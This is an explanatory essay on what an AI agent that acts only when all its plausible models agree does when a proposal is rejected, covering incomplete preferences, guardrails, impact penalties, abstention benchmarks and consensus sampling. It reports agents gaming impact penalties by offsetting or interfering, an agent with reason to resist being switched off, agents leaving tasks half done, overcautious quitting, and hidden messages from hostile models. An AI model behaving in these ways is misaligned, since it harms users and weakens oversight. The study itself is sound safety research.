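# Choosing the default action for an AI agent that acts only when all its models agree

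## What the unanimity rule decides and what it leaves to a default

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions and carries them out, such as opening a valve, steering a car or deleting files. To choose well, it needs a model, which is a description of how the world will respond to its actions. The evidence seldom singles out one model, so one cautious design keeps every model that the agent has not ruled out. These are the agent's plausible models. The agent evaluates a proposed action under each of them and acts only if they all approve it, a rule called the unanimity gate. A model approves an action if the action scores well enough when the agent assumes that model is true.

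The situation continues after the agent refuses a proposal. A car that does not overtake is still moving, and a server on which the agent deletes nothing still has a full disk. The agent will do something next, even if it is only to send no command. Its default action is what it does when no proposal passes the gate. This may be a single act or a whole policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation). Two agents with identical models and gates can behave very differently if their defaults differ.

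### Preferences with gaps in them

Expected utility theory does not need a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory gives the decision maker one utility function, which scores outcomes, and one probability function, which weights them. An option's expected utility is the weighted average of its outcomes' scores. Every option gets one number, so for any two options, either one is better or they tie. Economists call such preferences complete. The entry lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. Someone who can say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% cannot compute a single expected utility for an option whose outcome depends on rain.

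Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, worked out what remains of the theory without completeness. The paper, which Bewley, a Yale economist, first circulated in 1986, keeps most of the usual assumptions. Preferences are transitive, more utility is better, and mixing two options with the same third one does not change their order. From these he proved that a decision maker's preferences correspond to a set of probability distributions, Π, where the standard theory has a single distribution. The decision maker prefers x to y exactly when

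$$E_\pi[x] > E_\pi[y] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

where $E_\pi[x]$ is the expected utility of x under the distribution π. If each plausible model supplies one distribution, this is the unanimity gate applied to a pair of options. Bewley's set also contains all mixtures of its members, but these add no extra hurdle. The advantage of x over y under a mixture is a weighted average of its advantages under the separate models, so if x wins under each of them it wins under every blend.

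The rule does not rank two options when the models disagree about which is better. If x is better under ten distributions and y is better under one, the decision maker prefers neither, but the options are not tied. Adding a penny to x would break a tie, whereas here it usually changes nothing because y is still better under the eleventh distribution.

*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one rule for choosing when the models disagree about which option is better. The rule, called maximality, permits any option as long as the agent doesn't prefer another to it. Maximality uses the same preference relation as Bewley but isn't cautious, because it permits a proposal that turns out disastrously under one model, provided that no single alternative beats it under every model. *Partially rational preferences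 under ambiguity* (2025) compares Bewley's preferences with "justifiable" ones, which reverse the burden of proof. Under these, x counts as at least as good as y if its expected utility is at least as high under at least one distribution in the set. Justifiable preferences rank every pair of options, but they are not transitive. A unanimity-gated agent's caution must therefore come from something other than comparing expected utilities.

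### Inertia, and what the status quo is

Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which the decision maker stays with the status quo unless he prefers an alternative to it. He concedes that choosing a programme incomparable to the status quo would be just as rational, so inertia is "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not a consequence of it. The unanimity rule therefore does not determine an agent's default action, and the designer has to choose one on other grounds.

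Inertia does give some protection. A person who chooses haphazardly among incomparable options can fall victim to a money pump, in which he pays a little to swap A for B, then swaps B for C and C for A, and ends up with A again and less money. Under inertia, each accepted swap must raise expected utility under every distribution, so a chain of swaps cannot lead back to its starting point.

Under Bewley's rule of keeping to the status quo, "rejection of a new alternative means carrying on with previous plans", rather than doing nothing. He compares programmes, each of which assigns an action to every state that the decision maker might reach. If a new decision problem arrives by surprise and the old programme's actions are still available in it, the decision maker changes programme only if the new one is better in that problem under every distribution. In a second version of the assumption,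 the decision maker foresees that new options will appear. The status quo is then to leave those options unused while carrying on with the older parts of the programme. For example, someone who turns down a new investment still pays the mortgage. Similarly, an agent built on this account would finish an approved job if it refused a new instruction halfway through.

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives a medical case with the same structure, in which the default is the established treatment and the alternative is a new one. A doctor who finds the evidence for the new treatment inconclusive keeps the patient on the established one, which is very different from giving no treatment.

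Inertia also has drawbacks, as Bewley's own example shows. A person will earn 3 in a bad state of the world and 5 in a good one. He thinks the probability of the bad state is between 1/6 and 1/3, and he can borrow against this income to spend now. If he ignores the possibility of being offered insurance, borrowing 2 is a good plan. An insurer then offers a contract that pays two units in the bad state in exchange for one in the good state. He refuses, because at a probability of 1/6 the contract lowers his expected utility. Had he considered insurance beforehand, he could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little cover if the offer came. Bewley shows that this plan beats the original under every probability in the range, however small the chance of an offer. The refusal was correct given the original plan, but that plan should have allowed for insurance. A gate that compares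 each new proposal with the existing plan carries the plan's omissions into later decisions.

*Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay, raises a more general objection. One of its two writers, John, retracts his earlier view that agents with incomplete preferences waste nothing. The essay's example is two people who share a pizza and swap it only if both gain.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
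|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose that before any offers arrive, each gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Some mushroom outcomes then become pepperoni, and both do better on average. A committee that keeps the status quo whenever its members disagree therefore misses gains that all of them would have welcomed.

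It is less clear how far this carries over to an agent with several plausible models. John and David disagree about pizza but agree about which offers are likely to come. The essay itself describes different beliefs as a problem for the argument, and plausible models do differ in their beliefs. A waiver that helps under one model's forecast of future proposals may do harm under another's. The objection does show that inertia can lead to large losses over a long run of decisions, even if each refusal looks prudent.

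### The comparative gate

Designers can build unanimity into an agent in two ways, and the default serves a different purpose in each. One is a comparative gate, which follows Bewley and admits a proposal only if it is worth more than the default under every plausible model. The default is then both the option a proposal must beat and what the agent does if the proposal does not pass.

Take a proposal and two possible defaults, with the expected utility of each under three models:

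| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Verdict on the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 4 | 6 | 5 | |
| Stronger default | 3 | 5 | 6 | vetoed |
| Weaker default | 2 | 5 | 4 | passes |

The same proposal, evaluated with the same three models, can be vetoed or carried out depending on the default. Compared with the stronger default, it gains 1 under models 1 and 2 but loses 1 under model 3, and one loss is enough for a veto. Compared with the weaker default, it gains 2, 1 and 1 under models 1, 2 and 3, so the agent goes ahead.

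Other cautious-sounding rules would have let the proposal through both times. With equal weights on the models, the proposal averages 5 and the stronger default about 4.7. The worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which Bewley treats as the main rival to his own theory, scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the set of models, which gives 4 for the proposal and 3 for the stronger default. It ranks every pair of options, so it never needs a fallback. The comparative gate instead uses the worst difference between proposal and default (work on baseline policies uses a closely related quantity, robust baseline regret), so a proposal with a respectable worst case can still fail by scoring below the default under at least one model.

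The stronger default is at least as good as the weaker one under all three models, and it blocks the proposal. Improving the default makes the agent less likely to change course, while a poor default makes it more active because almost any proposal is an improvement. The gate only compares proposals with the default, so if the default is catastrophic under every model, a proposal that is slightly less catastrophic under every model will pass.

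The order of proposals also matters. In Bewley's first version of inertia, an accepted option becomes the starting point for later comparisons. Suppose the agent begins with the weaker default and will receive two proposals, the one in the table and another worth 3, 6 and 6. Each beats the default under every model, but neither beats the other, since model 1 favours the first and model 3 the second. The agent therefore accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other. Bewley accepts that two people with the same preferences may choose differently and that neither will want to switch afterwards.

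### The threshold gate

A threshold gate rejects a proposal if any plausible model predicts harm above an absolute limit, regardless of what would happen otherwise. The default then serves only as a fallback. The designer doesn't have to calculate its value under every model, as a comparative gate requires, and so may never do it.

Suppose the gate uses low utility as a proxy for harm and rejects any action that at least one model in the table values below 4.5. The proposal fails because model 1 values it at 4. If the fallback is the weaker default, the agent then does something worth 2, 5 and 4, which is worse than the rejected proposal under every model. Putting the default through the same gate would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the default also fails and the agent still has to do something.

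*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a threshold gate called a guardrail. The paper motivates it with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote could overrule her, whereas the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than hers, so it is a safe upper bound.

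Theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail uses only those with enough support. It ranks all the theories by posterior probability (their probability given the data so far) and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If four theories have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and α is 0.2, the guardrail keeps only the first two. It drops the third because 15/95 is about 0.16, which is below α. Lowering α to 0.1 brings the third back in. The guardrail then rejects an action if the probability of harm under any retained theory is above a limit C.

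The guarantee requires that the true theory be among the candidates from the beginning and that α be small enough. Let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step and the real risk of an action never exceeds the highest estimate in the set.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on what they call an exploding bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from its rewards. If a reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which puts profit and safety in conflict. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers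 ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

With α near 1, the guardrail used few theories and rejected few actions, and the agent often blew itself up. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were low. A comparison guardrail that had access to the true theory avoided nearly all explosions when C was strict, but not when C was 0.1. C limits only the risk of each action, and a 10% risk taken 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion during the run.

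The set-up specifies the fallback: "If all actions are rejected, the episode terminates." Termination forfeits future reward but cannot cause harm, because harm in this game means an excessive reward and the agent receives no more rewards. No theory has to assess termination. The low explosion rates at small α therefore depend partly on a default that the game's rules make harmless. The experiment is good evidence about the filter and about how much reward a strict filter gives up, but it provides no evidence about an agent that cannot exit, such as a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway.

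*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026), a recent design for office and coding agents, describes the fallback in more detail. It considers agents that act on remembered information that may be out of date. For example, an agent remembers that a directory holds disposable files, but it cannot rule out that someone has since started using the directory for shared results. Deletion would be unsafe in that situation, so the gate blocks it. The system then tries a quick and easy check, such as looking up who owns the directory. If no check is worth making, it defers the decision, escalates it for outside approval or abandons the task.

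In their simulator, with checks switched off, the gated agent completed 44.7% of tasks, acted unsafely in 2.5% of episodes and fell back to its default action in the remaining 52.8%. The unsafe action rate includes only actions the agent committed to, so a fallback counts as safe however much harm the delay would have caused. When allowed up to two checks, the agent never fell back and completed 97.4% of tasks, but the checks always returned a correct answer and each episode contained only three to six candidate situations.

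Akewar and Ranjan also ran a version in which the true situation was missing from the candidates about 10% of the time. The share of episodes with unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, but the agent still never fell back to its default, because the remaining candidates agreed on the wrong action and the gate allowed it. Even an excellent default helps only when at least one plausible model predicts that the action is unsafe.

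Where the models do disagree, these are the main candidates for what the agent should do:

- It can do nothing, which means sending no command (a no-op) and leaving the environment to its own dynamics.
- It can follow a baseline policy, an existing rule of behaviour already in use, until it has an approved improvement.
- It can carry out the remaining steps of the last approved plan, the most recent one to have passed the gate.
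- It can move to a minimal risk condition, which in automated driving is a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip.
- It can hand over to a human, who takes the decision or the controls.
- It can take a step that it is able to undo at acceptable cost, or one that gathers information and may settle the disagreement.

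## Doing nothing: what inaction means for an artificial agent

Doing nothing looks like the easiest default to specify, because the designer only has to withhold commands. However, people who build and study AI agents use the phrase for at least five different things:

- Nobody ever deployed the agent, so the world runs as it would have without it.
- The agent is running but has sent only no-ops since its task began.
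- The agent has acted until now and sends a no-op at the present step.
- The agent gives no output, as when a chatbot returns no answer.
- The agent quits a task partway through and leaves the remaining steps undone.

The first two are alternative histories. An agent that has already been working for an hour can't choose them, so they can serve as a comparator but not as a default action. Only the last three are still available to the agent when a proposal fails.

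Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent doing nothing is different from the agent never having been installed, because its mere presence can influence its surroundings. Suppose a firm installs an agent to watch a server overnight and sends its night operator home. If the agent then does nothing, nobody is watching the server, whereas the operator would still be there if the firm had never installed the agent.

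### Inaction as a point of comparison

The most exact definitions of inaction come from research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to deduct points for breaking a vase on the way. An impact penalty is meant to cover such omissions. It lowers the reward according to how far the world has moved from some comparison state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as

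$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the comparison state, $d$ measures the difference between them and β sets the size of the penalty. This literature calls $s'$ the baseline, but it is a state and not a baseline policy.

The simplest choice for $s'$ is the starting state, $s_0$. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with this choice in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent would be penalized for a meal it had no part in. It avoids the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. A penalty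 based on the starting state therefore gives the agent a reason to interfere with any irreversible change, including changes that people want.

The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state that the world would have reached by now if the agent had sent only no-ops. In the notation of Lindner and colleagues, where $T$ is the distribution over states that results from following a given policy,

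$$s'_t \sim T(s_t \mid s_0, \pi_{\text{no-op}}).$$

The customer eats the sushi in this alternative history too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The same comparison causes a problem in a second example, where a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for the difference between the world and the comparison state. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

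Stepwise inaction removes the incentive by starting the comparison from the previous state instead of the first one:

$$s'_t \sim T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi_{\text{no-op}}).$$

The agent now incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, at the step when it lifts the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safely off the belt, so the agent has no difference left to reduce.

The measure of difference, $d$, matters as well. One candidate is unreachability, which depends on how hard it would be to get back to the comparison state. It takes its maximum value after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

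$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states and $R(x; y)$ is how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula averages the loss of reachability over every state. Two vases, each intact or broken, have four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

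Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent with different combinations of baseline and measure in these small grid worlds. With the relative reachability measure and the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent avoided interference, offsetting and indifference to the size of the damage. They present this as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

### Effects already in motion

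Only the stepwise inaction baseline describes something an agent can do when its gate closes, but it has a weakness that carries over to its use as a default. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, comparing a forecast in which the agent takes the action and then sends only no-ops with one in which it sends only no-ops from the present step on.

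Rollouts penalize the agent for the delayed damage but give it no reason to prevent that damage later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name, gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. In a version that Lindner and colleagues take from another of Krakovna's papers, wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. In another example from the post, a car accelerates and then holds its speed unless it brakes, so a no-op at a red light takes it straight through. Sending no command doesn't cancel the effects of earlier commands, so an agent that falls back on a no-op may let its own unfinished work cause harm.

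Vika suggests going back to the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every state in which its task remains complete. The agent would then close the door, because the door was never opened in the alternative history where the agent did nothing, and it would leave the rescued vase alone to keep earning the reward. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no distinct finished state, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard the choice of baseline as an open problem.

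These results matter for an agent that acts only when all its models agree, if those models measure harm as deviation from inaction. Under the stepwise measure, a no-op in a predictable environment has zero impact by construction, because it is compared with itself. Every plausible model will then approve it, whatever it leads to. Vika says the baseline is meant to show "what happens by default", not what should happen, so that the agent isn't penalized for changes it didn't cause. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the no-op is safe.

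Such a gate may also block actions so often that the agent spends most of its time carrying out its default. Lindner and colleagues note that where small disturbances grow, almost any action leads to a future unlike the one that follows a no-op. The penalty then deters ordinary movement as well as real damage, and the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at forecasting consequences.

### The case for inaction

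The practical argument for a no-op is its simplicity. It requires no forecast and no objective, and the designer can specify it in a line of code. An auditor can read the log to see whether the agent sent a command. It is much harder to check whether an agent chose the least harmful of several emergency measures.

After an agent makes a mistake, stopping can be safer than trying to repair the damage. Suppose an agent deletes a database table that it believes nobody uses, and the company's sales reports start to fail. It could restore the table from a backup, but it would plan the repair using the same models that it used to misjudge the table, and the error is probably still in them. The backup may be older than the agent thinks, and restoring it might overwrite a week of orders. If the agent stops, the damage is limited to one table, and people who know things that the agent doesn't can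 repair it.

This argument applies particularly well to an agent that acts only when all its models agree. If its plausible models make contradictory predictions about a repair, at least one of them is wrong, and the agent doesn't know which. Carrying out the repair anyway would mean trusting some of the models over the others.

One objection is that bad outcomes don't always come from bad models. An agent may correctly estimate that a job has a 5% chance of causing damage and then be unlucky. Its models are as good as before, so its plan for cleaning up deserves as much trust as the original plan did. Stopping would leave the damage in place until someone noticed, which could take days. The objection is weaker for a gated agent, which falls back on the no-op only when its models disagree about the repair.

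The argument from wrong models doesn't help when all the models share the same mistake, because they then agree and the agent never reaches its default. It also doesn't show that stopping is harmless, even if people judge harm from inaction more leniently than harm from action. Lindner and colleagues observe that a car whose driving system does nothing on a highway is likely to crash.

### Stopping halfway through a task

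Stopping can do damage even in a static environment if the agent has completed only part of a job. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some leading language models cancelled the flight, which they couldn't undo, before finding that there was no suitable seat. They then stopped and reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the passenger with no booking.

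*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents recognise when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory record, that means the agent should decline. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and an agent that acts at random can't expect more than 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at declining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks.

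The scoring combines a program that inspects the log for calls that change the environment with a language model that judges the agent's final message. The log inspection is the sort of audit that makes inaction attractive. But to count as abstaining, the agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification, so a silent no-op partway through a task fails the test.

A unanimity gate doesn't prevent the flight problem if it checks each step separately. Suppose every plausible model predicts that the agent will probably find a window seat, so they all approve cancelling the existing booking. The search then finds only a middle seat at three times the price. The models disagree about whether the passenger would want it, so the agent does nothing, and the passenger is left without a flight even though every decision followed the rule.

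Sometimes the designer can solve this by changing the order of the steps. Liu and colleagues say a well-calibrated agent should check availability before it cancels anything. A more general remedy is to use the inaction rollout and judge each step as if the agent will do nothing afterwards. Cancelling a flight and then doing nothing leaves the passenger stranded under every model, so the step fails the gate.

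Making a no-op acceptable at every step also blocks some tasks that the agent could have completed safely, because they have to pass through a bad intermediate state. The agent could never leave for the shop, because opening the front door and then doing nothing would expose the vase to the wind, even though the agent would have closed the door a second later. If an airline allows only one booking per passenger, the agent could never change a flight, because it would have to cancel the old booking before making the new one.

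### No answer as the default

For a system that produces text or images, doing nothing means returning no output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) analyses this kind of inaction precisely. It addresses harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The method combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. It returns an output only when enough of the models could have produced it. This is similar to the decision of an agent that acts only when all its plausible models agree, although the agent's models describe the world rather than generate outputs.

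The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from lowest to highest.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Writing $p_{(i)}(y)$ for the i-th lowest probability, the acceptance ratio is

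$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}.$$

Suppose there are three models and two of them are safe. The algorithm accepts an output with probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average of all three. If all three assign it the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts it. If they assign it 0.002, 0.004 and 0.03, the averages are 0.003 and 0.012, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.25. If only one model could have produced the output, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the algorithm always rejects it.

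Let U be any set of unsafe outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning something in U is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models:

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U).$$

In this formula, $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the i-th lowest risk among the models. If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million and R is 10, the combined system's risk is at most one in 100,000. The bound holds for every U, so nobody has to define or recognise unsafe outputs in advance.

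The cost is abstention. Let Z be the chance that the algorithm accepts an output in a single round, which measures how far the models' probabilities overlap. The chance of abstaining is exactly

$$(1 - Z)^R.$$

With R = 10, the system abstains about 11% of the time if Z is 0.2 and about 90% of the time if Z is 0.01. A larger R reduces abstention but loosens the risk bound. Z is likely to be small for long answers, because two harmless language models can word the same content in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, tightly specified outputs such as yes-or-no decisions.

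The method is closest to a unanimity gate when s is 1. Acceptance then depends on the lowest probability that any model assigns to the output, so any model can block it by assigning it zero probability. The risk bound still holds, but one hostile model can force the system to abstain every time.

In a test they call a sanity check, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary image sources with one that hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a doctored picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling returned no doctored pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of doctored pictures could be as high as 12%. The hostile source was also easy to isolate because it gave all its probability to its own picture.

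The guarantee treats abstention as "safe by definition" because the set U contains only outputs, and abstaining isn't one. An algorithm that never answers therefore has zero risk. This is reasonable when a user wants a picture of a horse, but less so when a nurse is waiting for a dose calculation and silence may delay treatment. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out harms that arise over several interactions, which would usually include the harm from missing answers.

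### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It records rejected outputs and, after R rejections, shortlists those with the highest acceptance ratios. It then returns the shortlisted output with the largest total probability among the models that rate it most probable. It uses this second criterion because hostile models can suppress a safe answer by giving it very low probabilities.

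Replacing abstention with an answer adds a term to the risk bound:

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \mu(U) + (1 - Z)^R \cdot \rho(U).$$

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models and ρ(U) is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because Z is above zero, so $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks exponentially as R grows. This holds in the limit, but the term can still be large in practice. With Z = 0.01 and R = 10, $(1-Z)^R$ is 0.90, so the bound includes 90% of the fallback's risk. Reducing that to below 1% would take 459 rounds. The first term would then be 459 times the safe models' risk, and the proof would require at least 459 models.

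The paper's experiments show the same problem. They simulated groups of safe and hostile models, with 8,000 repetitions of each experiment. The original sampler abstained in 72% to 83% of cases. Its abstention rate is $(1-Z)^R$, the same multiplier treated as negligible in the proof. The new method must therefore have relied on its fallback for about three-quarters of its answers.

The headline result is a rise in the "safe rate" from 12.6% to 77.4%. This is the share of all cases that end with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention counts against the original sampler. Subtracting the safe answers and the abstentions from 100% gives the share of answers that came from unsafe models:

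| Method and setting | No answer | From a safe model | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsafe models in the minority | 71.8% | 20.4% | 7.8% |
| Always answers, same setting | 0% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Original, unsafe models collude | 83.0% | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| Always answers, same setting | 0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Always answering roughly doubles the number of answers from unsafe models in both settings, but it also produces many more from safe ones. If silence does no harm, always answering is worthwhile in the first setting only when the harm from an unsafe model's answer is less than about 6.7 times the benefit from a safe model's answer. The criticism of the original method is strongest in the case of collusion, where the method seldom answers and more than nine in ten of its answers come from unsafe models.

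### Telling agents that they may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested whether language-model agents become safer if their instructions allow them to quit (*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, 2025). They ran 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The requests are well-meant but leave out important information. In one, a user asks the agent to move all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

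Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting, the second set said the agent could quit at any time, and the third listed situations in which it had to, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any available action. It also told the agent not to quit if it had a definitely safe option or could safely find out more. The third set is close to a unanimity gate written in plain English, with quitting as the default action.

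A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The third version raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by about 0.17, averaging over the published scores. In the authors' illustration of the Bitcoin task, the agent with this weaker instruction notices the ambiguity and sends the money anyway. Results for the third version varied widely between models:

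| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.89 → 1.32 | 1.07 → 0.94 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

The scoring rules account for part of the improvement. An agent that correctly quits an ambiguous task to ask for clarification gets 3 for safety, the top mark, and 2 for helpfulness. Most models already averaged about 1 for helpfulness, so a correct refusal could raise that score even though the user's task remained undone. The tasks were also likely to go wrong, so the study provides little evidence of how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work. *AgentAbstain* measures this with paired tasks.

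The quitting agent in the Bitcoin example had only read a note when it stopped, so the user's money stayed where it was. It also asked him which address to use, which goes beyond doing nothing and begins to hand the decision to a human. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that regulators could easily check for quitting instructions. An inspector can confirm that the instruction is in the prompt, but that doesn't show the model will follow it. Llama 3.1 8B had the same instruction as Claude 4 Sonnet and almost never followed it.

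## Why doing nothing is not neutral when the environment changes on its own

The agent lost nothing by waiting for an answer in the Bitcoin task, but other environments change in the meantime. Water flows, batteries run down and infections spread whether or not an agent acts. This kind of change is called drift.

Suppose an agent controls the outlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank contains 60 litres, and another 5 flow in every minute. The valve is closed, and opening it would let out 10 litres a minute. Some of the agent's plausible models predict that this water would drain away harmlessly, but others predict that it would cause damage downstream. Because the models disagree, the agent falls back on a no-op, which leaves the valve closed. The remaining 40 litres of space fill in 8 minutes and the tank overflows, as all the models predicted it would if the valve stayed closed.

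### The argument and its premises

The tank case is one instance of a general argument:

1. A no-op has its own transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is.
2. Under drift, these probabilities lead to new states.
3. Some of the new states are worse than the present one under every plausible model.
4. An agent that sends a no-op when it could have sent another command selects the outcomes that follow from the no-op.

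An agent can therefore select an outcome that all its models consider bad by doing nothing.

The claim about transition probabilities is true by definition in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent's environment. The process defines the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action, and the no-op is one of the actions. In a static environment, $P(s \mid s, \text{no-op}) = 1$, so the no-op leaves the state unchanged, but in the tank, a minute of no-op raises the level from 60 to 65 litres.

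The effect of a no-op also depends on how engineers designed the equipment. Many valves have a spring that moves them to a fixed position when the control signal stops. An agent that sends no signal will flood the room if the spring closes the valve, or send water downstream if the spring opens it.

Whether waiting lets things get worse depends on the environment. Many environments barely change over the time that matters, and some improve on their own, as when a fever passes or a traffic jam clears. The models may also disagree about the drift. If some of them predicted that the inflow would stop within five minutes, the models would disagree about waiting as much as about opening the valve. A rule that required agreement on every action, including waiting, would then reject both, so an agent that waits anyway is making an exception for waiting.

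The last premise is only that the agent picked one course from several, not that the agent or the people who built it are as responsible for a flood as they would be for damage done by opening the valve.

The argument also does not mean that waiting is always a mistake. Suppose the overflow would cost £10,000 and the pessimistic models predict £3,000 of damage downstream. Opening the valve is then better than the no-op under every model, so a comparative gate that uses the no-op as its comparator allows it. A threshold gate with a limit of £2,000 still blocks the valve from opening, so the agent accepts a certain loss of £10,000 to avoid a possible loss of £3,000. If the pessimistic models predict £50,000 of damage, both gates keep the valve closed, and this may be sensible. On expected cost alone, waiting is better if the pessimistic models have more than a 20% chance of being right. But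 this is a choice between two risks, and the agent makes it without comparing them.

One argument for the no-op is that its effects are more predictable, because people have usually watched a system run by itself for much longer than they have watched an agent interfere with it. People can also prepare for a harm they can predict, for example by moving equipment out of the room below the tank, but the forecast only helps if somebody acts on it. The evidence about drift may also be out of date once an agent has replaced the people who used to keep the system stable. For example, years of records from a server with a night operator are poor evidence of how it will run at night without one.

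### Restless bandits

Operations researchers have a formal model of options that change while nobody attends to them. It builds on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision maker has several projects and can work on only some of them at a time. In the classical version, according to *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (2020), a project doesn't change while nobody works on it. Neglecting a project then only delays it, and a simple rule is optimal. The decision maker gives each project a score, called the Gittins index, that depends only on that project's state, and works on the project with the highest score.

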